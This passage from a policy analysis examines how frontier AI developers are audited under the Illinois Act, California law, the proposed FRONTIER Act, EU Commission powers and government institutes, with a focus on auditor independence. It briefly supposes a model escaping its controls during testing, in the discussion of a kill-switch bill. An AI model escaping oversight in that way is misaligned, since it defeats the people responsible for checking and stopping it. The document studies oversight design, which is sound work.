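Auditors in Illinois must judge whether a developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements, which consist largely of following the developer's own "frontier AI framework", the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as the risks of using models inside the company, but it does not set a required level of safety. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that promised to delay any model that failed a certain test could fail its audit after one breach, while one that promised only to consider a delay could pass every year.

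The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that earns money by installing the developer's products could audit the developer. The developer can also choose a different auditor the following year if it dislikes a report. The Gujarat trial removed this pressure by assigning auditors at random. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the state's own costs, but it won't use the money to pay auditors.

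Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, places three limits on auditors' ties to the platform that the Illinois Act does not. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell any in the next 12, and must be replaced after ten years.

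An Illinois auditor is entitled to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff. It protects safety employees who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among the recipients.

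The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and explain any redactions as far as secrecy allows. It may redact material to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy. If a developer removed an embarrassing passage and called it a trade secret, officials might need to go to court to find out.

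The Act's fines are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, and the publicity after a bad audit would probably cost the company more. The Act also gives the state no power to stop a dangerous model.

Nobody checks AI auditors, and they don't need a licence. They must disclose their conflicts of interest, have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but such standards hardly exist for frontier AI. Government institutes may help to develop them. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of such institutes whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, issued a best-practice document on third-party evaluators. The network wants evaluators to support "trusted adoption" of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). This is a reasonable goal, but examiners must also be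 willing to show that some systems do not deserve trust.

### Licensing the examiners

California will vet examiners but will not require anyone to hire one. By January 2028, its Government Operations Agency must decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" and when to suspend them. The agency can consider their expertise, conflicts of interest, lapses in computer security and any conduct that casts doubt on their integrity. An organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the organisation's conclusions.

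A developer's main incentive to use one of these organisations may be legal protection. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards will be relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that pays for an audit for this reason would prefer a favourable verdict. Developers will also have some influence over the standards, because the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups. These engineers' knowledge will be useful, but they may resist tests that their employers would fail.

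On the same day, the governor signed a second bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 draft that required auditors to enrol, prohibited conflicts of interest and had the same agency handle reports of misconduct. A registry gives clients and employees somewhere to complain about a bad auditor, but when the auditor and the client both want a lenient result, neither has much reason to complain.

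The FRONTIER Act would combine licences with compulsory examinations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the Illinois one. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, so developers would have slightly less freedom in writing them than under the Illinois law.

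Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge both whether the framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. The developer therefore could not soften a final report before officials saw it, although it might still influence drafts.

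Several other provisions address problems that have arisen in METR's work. If a verifier learned that an earlier reassuring verdict no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. Officials could ask for a review of redactions they thought too broad, and the government could read the unredacted report. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. In the earlier model of a selfish examiner, such checks raise q, the chance that someone exposes a misleading report.

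The bill would raise L, what a verifier loses if it is exposed, in one way and lower it in another. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the weakness and recommended a sufficient repair. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where someone could prove that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier would therefore risk its licence but would not have to pay for the damage. Without this protection, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

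The bill does little about the developer's choice of verifier. The largest developers could still pick from the licensed list, and nothing in the bill clearly stops them from changing verifiers after a bad report. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. These reports might show that lenient verifiers won more business, but Congress would need to pass another law to change this.

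The standard is also hard to apply. The bill counts risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model might speed up cancer research but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the model would pass if a verifier estimated that it would save 200. An optimistic verifier could approve almost any model this way, and nobody could easily prove the estimate wrong.

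The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier or refusing it access. It would not directly fine a developer for failing to fix a weakness, though later regulations could require fixes. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend use of the model, even inside the company. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has promoted licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

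As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain, since different parties will control Congress and the White House.

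### When the European Commission can choose

Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test each model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risk.

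The code also protects evaluators who study a model after its release. The developer must not train on their test questions without permission. It must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the developer's disclosure policy, which should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than many evaluators get by negotiation. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

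Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model without the developer's consent if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if it suspects a serious risk to the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the Illinois fine for a first violation.

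Developers have little power over experts whom the Commission appoints, because they don't pay them and cannot replace them after an unwelcome finding. In the model, d, the extra risk of losing the relationship after a bad report, is therefore close to zero. But the Commission can examine AI models only for certain reasons, so its examinations are not a substitute for routine audits. It is also unclear how far its powers cover models that a company uses only internally. The Trump administration has repeatedly attacked the EU's technology rules, so an order to examine an American developer could start a diplomatic dispute.

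### Government institutes as examiners

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no such powers and depend on voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on safety testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given the British institute access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor that August. Access has improved since then, but a developer could still end it.

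A publicly funded institute does not need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. Its staff may also have security clearances and access to secret intelligence about how criminals and foreign governments use AI.

The government can put pressure on the institute too. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, it gave the centre the job of both testing models and defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also wanted the world to choose American AI.

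An executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 keeps government access to AI models voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can show the government certain models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

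Some members of Congress want to make government testing compulsory. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy that developers of the most powerful models would have to join, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill under which the National Security Agency would review such models before release. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline, normally 30 days. A government that wanted to avoid delaying a favoured domestic company could therefore give the agency too few staff to finish the review in time.

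The government also needs the power to act on what examiners find. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only if they occur outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If an examiner saw a model escape its controls during a test, that alone would not trigger the power. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

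### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics worry that compulsory audits will become a box-ticking exercise, and Brundage and colleagues list this among the most urgent dangers for their own proposal. If the law specifies tests, developers will learn to pass them, and the tests will soon be out of date. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act does not fix any method in law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice.

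This works best when failures are frequent enough to show which verifiers are careless. Suppose a developer with a careful verifier has a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and one with a careless verifier has a 2 per cent chance. The chance of going five years without a catastrophe is about 98 per cent with the careful verifier and 90 per cent with the careless one, so the government would learn very little from waiting. It would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, and it would need its own experts to do that.

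Experts are already scarce. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, warns that if only a few organisations can assess a model, a shortage of appointments could have the effect of a ban. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a market for verifiers to attract enough people, including former engineers at major AI companies and insurance industry veterans. Guaranteed demand would probably draw people in, but many of the new verifiers would then be judging former colleagues.

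The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take a new client, and verifiers could subcontract specialised work. If only one verifier had a licence by then, it would have little to fear from a dissatisfied developer but also little competitive pressure to improve. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But government agencies have to recruit from the same small pool of people, and usually pay less than developers do.

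Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the companies these laws cover. The Illinois law requires audits only of developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $5 million audit (an invented but generous figure) would take at most 1 per cent of a covered developer's revenue. Separate audits for many states would be more burdensome, but Illinois already allows developers to comply by meeting a federal audit requirement that is at least as strict, if one exists. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But most of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, and the estimate does not isolate the cost of audits.

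Compulsory audits could also strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily pay for them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits without endorsing the whole bill. The company may want stronger safety rules, prefer one national law to many state laws, or both. The bill's spending thresholds exempt small newcomers, but not a challenger that has spent over $1 billion and is only beginning to earn revenue.

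The last common objection is that every extra examiner could leak secrets. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let developers require confidentiality and control how auditors handle sensitive material, and both exempt sensitive reports from freedom-of-information requests. These protections can make the auditors harder to check. If a developer forbids an Illinois auditor to keep notes, the auditor might be unable to show later how it reached its verdict. The FRONTIER Act handles this better for the largest developers, because both the company and the verifier would have to keep the supporting material for at least five years and show it to the government on request.
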